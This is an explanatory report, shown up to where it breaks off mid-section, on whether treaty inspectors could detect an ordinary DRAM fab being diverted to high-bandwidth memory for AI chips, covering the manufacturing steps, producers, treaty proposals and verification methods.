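# Switching ordinary DRAM factories to high-bandwidth memory: could inspectors tell, and how fast could it happen?

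## What high-bandwidth memory is and why a treaty might monitor it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of memory that sits beside the processor in nearly all leading AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Memory makers build it from the same kind of silicon dies as the memory in a laptop or phone, and largely on the same production lines. Several proposed international agreements on AI would cap or track the production of AI chips, and inspectors might monitor HBM, among other components. Under such an agreement, the owner of a factory declared as making ordinary memory could switch the factory to HBM. How much this matters depends on whether inspectors could tell the two kinds of production apart, how long a switch takes, and how much HBM the factory would make before anyone noticed.

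### From ordinary memory to HBM

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the standard working memory of computers. It stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. Makers produce it in factories called fabs, which build circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer holds hundreds of copies of the same circuit, sometimes well over a thousand, which the maker cuts apart into separate chips, or dies. Most of these dies are sold as commodity DRAM, general-purpose memory such as the DDR5 in PCs and servers and the LPDDR5 in phones.

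HBM is also made from DRAM dies. The maker stacks eight, twelve or more of them on a base die, which connects the memory to the processor. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the dies and link the layers. A packaging company, most often the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, then places the stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. The short distance and dense wiring allow a very wide connection. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that still earns most HBM revenue, has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for a DDR5 module.

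AI accelerators need that width because a processor can only calculate with data that has reached it. A language model has to read most or all of its stored parameters to write each new piece of text, and it does little arithmetic on each parameter. Nvidia's H100 accelerator holds 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read all of it in about 24 milliseconds. A desktop PC with two channels of DDR5 would need nearly a second to read the same amount, and an accelerator supplied at that speed would be idle most of the time. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces the problem back to 1994, when William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for processor speeds increasing faster than memory speeds. SK hynix, working with the processor company AMD, produced the first HBM chip in 2013. AMD put it in a gaming graphics chip two years later, and Nvidia brought it to data centres in 2016.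 Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses it.

HBM has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that the four largest US designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of their component spending in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13% for the logic dies that do the computing.

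HBM matters to a treaty mainly because of who buys it. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the advanced logic went into phones, PCs and network equipment. A limit on HBM would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on advanced logic would affect many other products. This advantage does not extend to the previous step, in the DRAM fab, where lines that can make HBM dies also supply ordinary memory.

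Inspectors also have reason to monitor HBM where it is made, because packaging firms join it to the processor late in production and buyers can stockpile it before then. The US announced export controls on HBM in December 2024 that took effect a month later, and in that month Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung. AI Frontiers adds another 6 million from the preceding months and estimates that the combined stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. A treaty violator could likewise make the memory first and get processors later, although it would still need processors and packaging from plants that inspectors would presumably also be watching.

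### Who makes it

South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung and the United States' Micron make almost all HBM. AI Frontiers puts their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%. The revenue shares below are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Company | Share of HBM revenue | Share of the DRAM market |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 25% |
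| Samsung | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT | not listed | 10% |
| Nanya | not listed | 2% |
| Others | not listed | 1% |

The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% of HBM revenue and Samsung had 15%. The same article cites an analysis by the market researcher TrendForce, which found that SK hynix moved some production capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 when technical problems delayed its next generation of HBM, HBM4. Memory makers have shifted more production the other way, from standard DRAM to HBM, and this pushed DRAM prices up by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Memory companies therefore already switch between the two for commercial reasons.

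A treaty that monitored only today's HBM plants would mainly involve three companies. If it also had to rule out diversion, the use of a declared fab to make an undeclared product, it would have to cover the companies in the lower rows of the table too. The most obvious is CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, whose share of the DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in a year. In February 2026 it was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what the Korean firms first produced in 2016, and was reportedly developing HBM3, three to four years behind the leaders. AI Frontiers estimated at the time that Chinese makers would produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 H100-class accelerators, but called the estimate highly uncertain.

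### What the treaty proposals contain

The most specific proposal on memory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a draft treaty online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its notes recommend starting with the existing bottlenecks in the chip supply chain: HBM production, logic die fabrication, the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

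The same notes describe a stricter alternative, a ban on all new AI chips, in case tracking them proves infeasible. Inspectors would still have to check that chip plants were making only non-AI chips or had shut down. Ordinary memory fabs would keep running under a ban because phones and PCs would still need DRAM, so inspectors would also have to confirm that those fabs were making DDR5 rather than high-bandwidth memory.

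*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement from MIRI, with commentary. Its notes on chip production match those of the book's treaty almost word for word, so the two count as one proposal. Article VI lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor, along with logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production must stop where tracking is not feasible. The governing council may also cap annual AI chip output so that no country can build up a surplus and then leave the agreement.

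Three details of the article bear on ordinary memory fabs:

- Monitoring applies to facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". On a broad reading that covers every modern DRAM fab, and on a narrow one only plants that make HBM already. The draft leaves the definitions, and the monitoring methods, to an annex still to be written.
- When a monitored plant closes or changes its purpose, inspectors oversee the change, and if they are satisfied their monitoring ends. An HBM plant that went over to DDR5 could leave the regime this way with its TSV tools still on the floor, unless the inspectors insisted on their removal.
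- Trade in non-AI chips among member states stays unrestricted, and DDR5 would presumably count as non-AI. Nothing in the article would then follow diverted dies labelled as DDR5 once they had left the fab.

Neither the article nor its notes explain how to tell HBM fabrication from commodity DRAM fabrication. The notes call AI chips "easily differentiated" from products such as smartphone chips, partly because of their large HBM capacity. That is reasonable for a finished accelerator, where the HBM stacks are visible beside the processor, but it doesn't help with a half-processed wafer of DRAM. Elsewhere in the commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside, and give this as their reason for deferring the details.

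### What the verification reports add

The idea of monitoring chip fabs is a few years older. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed counting the world's AI chips at the production line, with measures such as continuous video of key machines. It estimated that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the relevant range for AI processors at the time. Later reports kept the idea and added methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals and listed fab inspections in three of them: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart (2024), and an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). For the MIRI draft, Koopmanschap and Barten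 list production tracking and production caps but not fab inspections, although the draft names HBM fabrication.

Wasil and colleagues want inspectors inside a plant to establish how many chips it makes and whether the chips conform to any agreed hardware rules. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors confirm the plant's declared capacity, look for unauthorised production and check for required security features, using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They rate all this as highly feasible within a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a cap on the number of chips and a restriction to authorised designs as examples of rules that inspections could enforce.

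Counting wafers is a weak check on diversion, because a memory fab could replace some of its DDR5 with HBM dies and still start the same number of wafers. Restricting fabs to authorised designs fits the problem much better, provided that inspectors can match a die to the design on file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) contains a version of this idea, in which analysts would infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking apart a finished chip. The passage concerns research into better AI processors, with TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as its example chipmakers. It does not discuss applying the technique to memory, though the technique could carry over.

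*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closest to addressing a declared fab that cheats, which it treats separately from secret production at undeclared fabs. For declared fabs, it suggests using instruments on the machines to record production levels, examining what the plant buys, and permanently monitoring everything that crosses the perimeter. For undeclared machines hidden inside a declared fab, it adds searching the building and checking it against its plans to find secret rooms. These measures would catch surplus chips, materials or machines. But if a fab used its declared machines to make high-bandwidth memory instead of ordinary DRAM, and kept to the declared quantity, there might be no surplus, at least until the wafers reached the steps that only stacked memory needs.

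The reports contain very little about memory fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite HBM as an example of a concentrated industry, where having only three producers makes it feasible to monitor production and, in the worst case, halt it. They do not discuss a declared memory fab that changes its product. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, published in March 2026, calls the chip supply chain easier to secure than data centres and mentions neither HBM nor memory fabs. A likely reason is that these writers have processors in mind when they write "AI chips". The argument from concentration is strong for processors, since a few TSMC plants make nearly all the advanced ones, but weaker for HBM, whose three producers also make most of the world's ordinary DRAM.

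### Declared fabs and their starting points

A country that wanted forbidden HBM could build a secret fab or misuse a declared one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because plants capable of making them are too large and complex to build unseen. They expect this to hold for some years, and the same reasoning should apply to advanced memory. Misusing a declared fab avoids this difficulty because the building, lithography machines and trained staff are already in place, and the owner has a legitimate reason to buy wafers and chemicals in large quantities.

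How serious this kind of diversion is depends on whether inspectors can tell from the dies, the equipment or the records that a fab has begun to make HBM dies. It also depends on the switch time, which is the time from the decision to divert to the first usable HBM stacks. The switch time affects how often inspectors need to visit. A yearly visit that reliably spotted new equipment would probably be enough if a switch took two years, but if it took two months, the visit could come long after the first stacks had left the building.

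How fast a fab could switch, and whether inspectors could tell, also depend on the equipment it starts with. A fab without through-silicon via (TSV) tools can make DRAM dies but cannot connect them vertically. To divert production to high-bandwidth memory, its owner would have to acquire new machines or send wafers to another site that has them, and then learn to use the process. Inspectors could look for purchases, deliveries and installation work.

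An equipped fab has TSV tools that are idle or used for some other product. One such product is 3DS memory, a type of server module that contains ordinary DDR dies stacked with TSVs but is not HBM. A former HBM line that now makes DDR5 also counts as equipped while it keeps the tools. The tools are not evidence of a violation, because the owner has an innocent explanation for them, so inspectors have to find out what they are being used to make.

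A mixed fab makes both declared HBM and commodity DRAM. It legally has the staff, tools and designs to make HBM, and diversion means making more HBM than the owner has declared. The inspectors' task is closer to accounting, because they must establish what fraction of the wafers became HBM.

These fabs differ in more than equipment. A company also needs experience to get a tolerable yield (the share of dies or stacks that work). SK hynix told investors in 2026 that its lead in yield, quality and customer trust "cannot be replicated in a short period of time" (quoted in Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). SK hynix benefits if investors believe this, and Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM revenue within a year. But Samsung had been making HBM for about a decade by then, so its recovery is a poor guide to how a newcomer without the equipment would fare.

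## How ordinary DRAM and HBM are made: shared steps and added steps

A silicon wafer goes through about 700 process steps to become conventional DRAM, and HBM adds around 19 more. These figures come from *HBM*, an overview by Applied Materials, an American company that sells much of the equipment for both. By that count, a DRAM fab already carries out more than 97% of the steps an HBM wafer needs. The true difference is somewhat larger, because the overview counts only "materials engineering steps" and its list stops before stacking and testing.

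### The steps every DRAM wafer goes through

In each DRAM cell, a transistor acts as a switch for a capacitor, which holds a charge of about 40,000 electrons. To build billions of these cells, the fab repeats the same cycle many times. It deposits a thin film on the wafer, covers the film with a light-sensitive coating, projects a pattern onto the coating through a mask, and etches away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves uncovered. The early rounds make the transistors, later rounds the capacitors above them, and the last rounds the metal wiring.

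The capacitors are among the hardest parts to make. Each one is about 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres wide, so the fab has to etch a deep, narrow hole and coat its walls with several flawless films, each a few nanometres thick. The sense amplifiers, which detect a cell's tiny charge, are at least as difficult, according to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

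Making HBM takes all of this work too. Patel, Koch and Tanj found that almost all the differences between DDR5, LPDDR5X, HBM3E and the graphics memory GDDR6X are in the peripheral circuits, which surround the memory cells and move data in and out. The cells and fabrication methods are similar in all four. To make HBM dies, a fab therefore needs a different mask set but can use the same lithography, etching and deposition machines.

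In a SemiWiki forum thread started by Xebec, *How "fungible" are memory maker fabs for switching between memory types?*, a commenter who reports having run fabs describes HBM as a new design that goes through the same process with TSVs added. Another commenter says some companies make HBM and DDR in different fabs because the two use different generations of the DRAM process. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, but the second point is consistent with what Samsung is doing. According to TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026), the company is building a line at Pyeongtaek for its latest HBM, which uses 1c, its newest DRAM process. A fab on an older process could not make that product just by switching to its masks. It would have to make an older HBM generation or upgrade its process first.

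### Etching and filling the vias

HBM makers form the TSVs partway through the sequence. The university lecture *3D Integration* (Chen, 2025) and *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) both distinguish three points at which the vias can be made: before the transistors (via-first), after the transistors but before the wiring is complete (via-middle), or in a finished wafer (via-last).

HBM seems to follow the via-middle order, judging by the process flow SK hynix presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company etches the silicon and fills the vias with copper, then adds metal wiring, thins the wafer, processes its back side, dices it and tests the product.

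The deep etch comes first and usually uses the Bosch process, which *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass* describes in detail. The machine alternates between removing silicon and coating the walls of the hole to protect them, which keeps the hole vertical. Vias in current HBM are about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, so in a die 50 micrometres thick they are about ten times as deep as they are wide. At this stage the vias are blind, meaning they stop inside the wafer, which is still about 775 micrometres thick. They are roughly a hundred times as wide as a DRAM capacitor, so the fab does not need its most advanced lithography machines to print them.

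Next, a chemical vapour deposition machine lines each hole with an insulator to stop current leaking from the copper into the silicon. It has to work at a low temperature because the transistors are already in place. A physical vapour deposition machine then adds a barrier, which keeps copper atoms out of the silicon, and a thin metal seed layer on which more copper can grow. If the seed layer is patchy, the finished via will contain voids. A plating machine fills the hole by passing an electric current through a copper solution, and a polishing machine removes the excess copper from the surface.

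Once the wiring is complete, the maker plates bumps onto the front of the wafer. These short metal pillars, usually copper with a cap of solder, will connect one die to the next. In a stack of test dies built for the 2021 study *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization*, the bumps were 20 micrometres across and 40 micrometres apart. Optical inspection machines check each bump's shape and look for defects.

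A DRAM fab already has machines for etching, deposition and polishing, but most of them are not suited to features this large. For example, polishing in packaging involves thicker films and takes longer than polishing in the fab, according to *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026). A second SemiAnalysis report, *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), calls the TSV tools the main bottleneck in converting DDR capacity to HBM. A maker has to add etchers, deposition machines and plating machines for the vias, and more bumping capacity because HBM wafers have bumps on both sides. The industry therefore measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers that can go through the TSV steps.

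Unlike the other DRAM dies in a stack, the top die has nothing above it, so it needs no TSVs and has bumps on one side only. Makers also leave it much thicker so that it can withstand handling. The wafers that supply top dies therefore skip the TSV tools. If inspectors counted only the wafers that went through those tools, they would miss about one in eight of the DRAM wafers used for 8-high HBM and one in twelve of those used for 12-high HBM.

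### Why finished DDR5 wafers cannot become HBM

With the standard via-middle process, a maker can't turn a stockpile of finished DDR5 wafers into HBM, because the fab has to etch the vias before it finishes the wiring. A via-last process looks more promising for someone trying to cheat, because it starts from finished wafers and, according to Chen's lecture, packaging companies can carry it out.

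The via-last route fails because a commodity DRAM die has cells, circuits and wiring where the vias would have to go, and the deep etch would destroy them. Even designs that add the vias late leave room for them from the start. In a nine-layer memory by C.-L. Lu and colleagues at Saimemory, which the VLSI Symposium (2026) featured among its papers, the vias pass through an oxide-filled trench that the designers reserved in the layout. A single via connects all the layers, and the silicon in each DRAM layer is only about 3 micrometres thick.

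A commodity die would also have the wrong circuits for HBM. Patel, Koch and Tanj give an HBM die 256 data connections, compared with 16 for an LPDDR chip. Tom's Hardware gives 128 for each HBM die, which is still eight times as many as LPDDR has. The HBM die also divides its memory differently. According to ServeTheHome's report of Micron's talk at Hot Chips, each die has several independent channels, with 128 separately accessible banks of cells in HBM3E and 256 in HBM4. The HBM die communicates with the base die through an interface built for TSVs. A DDR5 die has no such interface, so vias drilled into it would have nothing suitable to connect to.

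Supplying power is also a problem because each die in the stack has to pass current to the dies above it. For HBM3E, SK hynix redesigned the power network to spread the vias all around the die, where earlier designs had two banks of them. Patel, Xie and Bennett say the via layout is proprietary and one of the main differences between manufacturers.

Memory makers do stack DDR dies with TSVs, but they design those dies for stacking too. *8 Gb 3-D DDR3 DRAM Using Through-Silicon-Via Technology* (Kang, Chung and colleagues, 2010) describes an early Samsung example, a stack of four DDR3 dies in which one die, the master, handles outside communication for all four. This arrangement cut standby power by 50% and active power by 25%. The modern equivalent is 3DS server memory, which The Asia Business Daily's *Both Samsung and SK Hynix Say "Packaging Is Important"* lists alongside HBM among SK hynix's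 TSV products. A 3DS die has room for vias but still has DDR circuits, so a stack of them cannot replace HBM beside an accelerator.

Diversion therefore has to begin with an HBM mask set and wafers at an early stage of production. Finished commodity wafers cannot be used, nor can unfinished wafers already printed with DDR5 circuits. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron already have HBM designs, so they would need to order or reuse masks and wait for new wafers to come through the fab. A company without a working design would have to develop one first.

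### Thinning the wafer and finishing its back

After finishing the front, the maker turns the wafer over, grinds it down until the vias are close to the surface, and puts bumps on the back. Applied Materials counts nine of the 19 added steps on the back of the wafer and the other ten in making the vias and bumps on the front.

A wafer 300 millimetres wide and 50 micrometres thick would bend or break in the machines, so the maker first glues its front to a temporary carrier made of silicon or glass. A grinder then removes about 95% of the silicon, but it has to stop just short of the copper vias. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* explains that copper spreads quickly through silicon and makes circuits leak current. If the grinder touches a via, it also picks up copper and contaminates the next wafers. Makers therefore measure the depth of the vias before grinding,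 then expose the tips with a gentler etch.

Published figures for the final die thickness vary. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives 30 to 50 micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives around 50 micrometres for SK hynix's 16-high HBM4, but the dies must be thinner than that, because 16 of them would add up to 800 micrometres and the limit for the whole HBM4 stack is 775. An and Zhao's figure of one twenty-fifth the thickness of conventional DRAM comes to about 31 micrometres if they are comparing with a full-thickness wafer.

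Once the via tips are exposed, the maker covers the back of the wafer with an insulating film, polishes it, and plates bumps or copper pads onto the vias. Such thin silicon tends to curl, so some makers add another film whose tension counteracts this. The maker then releases the wafer from its carrier and cuts it into dies.

Manufacturers also grind and dice ordinary DRAM wafers before packaging, though they usually don't grind them this thin. HBM adds carriers, via exposure and back-side bumps. In *One-step TSV process development for 4-layer wafer stacked DRAM*, Kawano, Wang and colleagues (2021) list much the same extra steps for 3D-stacked DRAM in general: bumps on both sides, attaching and removing the carrier, and slow chip-by-chip stacking. They wanted a cheaper process because the cost of these steps limits where stacked DRAM can be used.

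### Stacking the dies

The base die comes from a separate wafer. Up to HBM3E, memory companies could make it on a DRAM process. With HBM4, the base die moves to a logic process, the kind used for processors, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes. I-Connect007 reports that SK hynix and Samsung are working on these dies with foundries, which make logic chips to order. A diverted fab could therefore make all the silicon for HBM3E itself, but it would need base dies from a logic plant to copy SK hynix's HBM4.

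The maker tests the DRAM dies before stacking, because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. It then stacks the good ones on the base dies, often before the base dies are cut from their wafer. Makers currently use two methods for this stacking.

In **thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF)**, the maker laminates a film over the bumps. A bonding machine then presses each die into place with heat, which melts the solder while the film fills the gap. The machine repeats this for every layer. The method requires film laminators and many thermocompression bonders.

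In **mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF)**, the maker stacks all the dies and then heats the whole stack once in a reflow oven to join them. A moulding machine then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens around the dies.

The two sets of tools overlap. SK hynix uses MR-MUF but also buys thermocompression bonders, presumably to position the dies and hold them in place before the reflow. Inspectors therefore cannot tell which method a plant uses from the presence of these bonders. SK hynix bought all of its thermocompression bonders from the Korean company Hanmi Semiconductor until autumn 2024. Digital Today reports that Hanwha Semitech has since become a second supplier.

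Bonders from different suppliers are also hard to interchange. Patel, Xie and Bennett report that a batch from ASMPT, another equipment maker, did not work for SK hynix's 12-high HBM3E. When Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix in April 2025 during a commercial dispute, Patel, Xie and Bennett expected that within months, if not weeks, SK hynix would be unable to ship its main products. A country that diverted a fab in violation of a treaty might also lose its suppliers' support.

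The sources disagree about which method needs more bonders for the same output. Patel, Xie and Bennett call MR-MUF far more productive because it joins all the layers at once, but according to ServeTheHome's live notes from SK hynix's talk, the film method has high productivity. The first account fits the process better because a film bonder has to heat and press each layer separately.

Hybrid bonding would change the equipment much more. It joins the copper pads of neighbouring dies directly, without bumps, so the maker would no longer need bumping tools for those joints. It would need new bonders, extremely flat and clean surfaces, and an oven that heats the stack to more than 200°C. Testing would become harder because a test probe can scratch a pad or leave particles on it.

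HBM4 production does not yet use hybrid bonding. SK hynix is mass-producing 12-high HBM4 with MR-MUF, and TrendForce expects it to do the same for the 16-high version, which customers are now testing (*SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High*, 2026). Samsung and Micron use TC-NCF, according to TrendForce (2025). Samsung confirms this for HBM3E, and TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) reports that Samsung kept conventional thermocompression bonding for HBM4. The same article gives 16-high HBM4E, the next version, as the earliest likely use of hybrid bonding. SK hynix's Jaesik Lee said at Hot Chips that his company does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready before HBM5. So for the next few years, someone diverting a fab could make competitive HBM with the current types of bonder.

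### How stacking losses compound

Each added layer is another chance for the stack to fail. If a share *y* of the bonds succeed and the stack has *n* bonds, the expected yield of the stacking step is

*Y* = *yⁿ*

A stack of eight DRAM dies on a base die has eight bonds. At 99% per bond, 0.99⁸ gives a yield of 92.3%, and twelve bonds give 88.6%. (Patel, Xie and Bennett, who use the same formula, print 87% for the 12-high stack, which seems to be a slip.) Small differences in the yield per bond become large differences in the finished stacks:

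| Yield per bond | 8-high stack | 12-high stack | 16-high stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 72.4% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 54.0% | 44.0% |

A failed stack also wastes the good dies inside it. If 99% of bonds succeed, a maker uses about 13.5 DRAM dies for each working 12-high stack. If 95% succeed, it uses about 22. A new maker with a low bonding yield could reduce the loss by building 8-high stacks, but each stack would hold less memory.

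The formula is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that every die is good when it goes into the stack. If 1% of the DRAM dies are faulty despite passing their tests, the yield of a 12-high stack at 99% per bond falls from 88.6% to 78.6%. Second, it treats each bond as independent, but Patel, Xie and Bennett point out that a slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer can accumulate until a higher layer fails.

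They also believe that HBM makers lose more in the fab than in packaging, largely because delivering power through the vias is hard. This makes published yields hard to interpret. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose from below 60% in February 2026 to nearly 80% in August. If all the losses had come from bonding 12-high stacks, the yield per bond would have risen from under 95.8% to about 98.2%. The reported yields may also reflect losses from faulty DRAM dies, in which case Samsung's yield per bond was higher than this throughout.

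### Where each step takes place

The DRAM fab makes the transistors, capacitors and peripheral circuits, and a packaging plant usually does the final stacking and testing. It is harder to say where the steps in between take place.

In a via-middle process, the wafer still needs wiring after the TSVs are formed, so TSV formation is closely tied to the fab. At SK hynix, however, the wafer-level packaging group develops the TSV process, runs its mass production and manages its yield, according to DIGITIMES. This group belongs to the Package & Test division, which SK hynix says takes over wafers after the fabs have finished with them.

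TrendForce, citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that SK hynix installed TSV equipment at its M15 plant in Cheongju. That campus mainly makes flash storage, while the company's main DRAM site is in Icheon. Either partly finished DRAM wafers are sent to Cheongju to receive their vias and last wiring, or the equipment there is mostly for the later steps of exposing the vias and finishing the back of the wafer. The industry uses "TSV equipment" for both, and the public reports do not make clear which is meant. SK hynix gave M15's growing TSV capacity as a reason for building a new DRAM fab, M15X, nearby.

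Thinning and back-side work can move to a separate hall or even another company. Amkor (2018), a packaging contractor, described a service in which it receives wafers with blind vias already formed, attaches carriers, thins the wafers, exposes the vias and adds the back-side metal. The service was for processors and the interposers beneath them, but the same division of labour would also suit HBM. SK hynix is building a dedicated plant for such work. TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on P&T7 Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju* (2026) gives the plant about 60,000 square metres of wafer-level packaging space on three floors and another 90,000 for wafer testing.

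The other makers also spread production over several sites:

- Samsung makes most of its chips in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong and packages HBM in Cheonan, according to Daum's *Samsung to expand Cheonan chip packaging facility for HBM ramp-up*. It is also planning an HBM plant in Onyang.
- Micron made its HBM wafers in Japan and packaged and tested the stacks in Taiwan as of January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Micron planned to open another HBM packaging plant, in Singapore, in 2026.
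- In China, Huawei's HBM effort involves two other companies. Patel, Xie and Bennett report that XMC makes the wafers and SJSemi packages them, at research scale as of August 2025.

A treaty that covered only the DRAM fab could therefore miss most of the added steps. Inspectors there might see the vias being etched, but the wafers could then leave for a packaging plant, just as DDR5 wafers do. To follow HBM production from start to finish, inspectors would need access to the packaging sites and a record of the wafers moved between the fab and those sites.

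The table below lists the steps in order. "Modified" means ordinary DRAM goes through a similar step with different masks, dimensions or settings. Wafers for the top die skip the via steps and get no bumps on the back.

| Step | Compared with ordinary DRAM | Main equipment | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors and capacitors | Shared | Lithography, etching and deposition machines | DRAM fab |
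| Peripheral circuits | Modified: new mask set | Same machines | DRAM fab |
| Deep etch of the vias | Added | Deep-silicon etcher | DRAM fab or the company's TSV hall |
| Insulating liner | Added | Chemical vapour deposition | Same as the etch |
| Barrier and metal seed | Added | Physical vapour deposition | Same as the etch |
| Copper filling | Added | Plating machine | Same as the etch |
| Polishing the copper | Added | Polishing machine for thick films | Same as the etch |
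| Remaining wiring | Modified: connects to the vias | Lithography, etching and deposition machines | DRAM fab or TSV hall |
| Bumps on the front | Added, or modified if the commodity product has bumps | Plating and inspection machines | Packaging hall |
| Attaching the carrier | Added | Temporary bonder | Packaging hall or contractor |
| Grinding | Modified: much thinner | Grinder | Packaging hall or contractor |
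| Exposing the vias | Added | Etcher, deposition and polishing machines | Packaging hall or contractor |
| Bumps or pads on the back | Added | Plating machine | Packaging hall or contractor |
| Removing the carrier | Added | Debonder | Packaging hall or contractor |
| Testing the DRAM dies | Modified: only good dies go into a stack | Wafer testers | Test hall |
| Dicing | Modified: thinner dies | Dicing machine | Packaging plant |
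| Making the base die | Added | DRAM or logic production line | DRAM fab up to HBM3E; logic foundry for SK hynix's and Samsung's HBM4 |
| Stacking | Added | Thermocompression bonders, with film laminators or with reflow ovens and moulding machines | Packaging plant |
| Testing the stack | Added | HBM testers | Packaging plant or test hall |

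## What measurements of the dies show

An HBM die has nearly the same memory cells as a commodity DRAM die but needs far more area to store the same amount of data. Patel, Koch and Tanj give a bit density (bits stored per unit of area) of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²) for SK hynix's DDR4 and 0.16 for its HBM3. At those densities, a 16-gigabit die covers about 54 mm² as DDR4 and 100 mm² as HBM3. If the dies were square, their sides would be about 7 mm and 10 mm, a difference an inspector could measure with a ruler.

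### Where the extra area goes

The TSVs account for little of the 46 mm² difference. When Samsung announced mass production of its second-generation HBM (HBM2) in 2016, it said each 8-gigabit die had over 5,000 TSVs. Five thousand vias, each 5 micrometres across, fill about 0.1 mm². Circuits have to keep some distance from a via, but even if each via needed a clear square 40 micrometres on a side, 5,000 of them would take up 8 mm², and 10,000 would take up 16 mm².

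Most of the remaining area presumably goes to the data connections, power network and many banks that make HBM fast. HBM3E has 128 banks, compared with at most 32 in a DDR5 die. These features are part of the layout, so an HBM die would look different from a DDR5 die even if the maker never etched the vias. This matters because the top die of each stack has no vias.

Size alone can mislead. A 32-gigabit commodity die at the DDR4 density would cover 108 mm², slightly more than a 16-gigabit HBM3 die. Inspectors therefore need the capacity as well as the area, and a more telling figure is the share of the die that the cells occupy. This share, *s*, is the number of bits per unit of area, *d*, multiplied by the area of one cell, *a*:

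*s* = *d* × *a*

If both SK hynix dies had cells of 0.0019 square micrometres (µm²), the cells would fill about 60% of the DDR4 die and 33% of the HBM3 die. A low share would be a good reason to look at the layout more closely, but it would not prove that a die is HBM, because peripheral circuits also take up much of the area in other fast or low-capacity memories.

### How the US defined advanced DRAM

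The United States has already tried to write a measurable definition of advanced DRAM for its export controls. Once a fab in China makes DRAM that meets the definition, American companies need a licence to supply the fab with many kinds of equipment, and Americans need one to support its production. *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, traces the changes to the definition.

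In October 2022 the bureau set the threshold at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The half-pitch, *F*, is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. A conventional DRAM cell covers about 6*F*², so at 18 nanometres its area is about 6 × 0.018² = 0.00194 µm².

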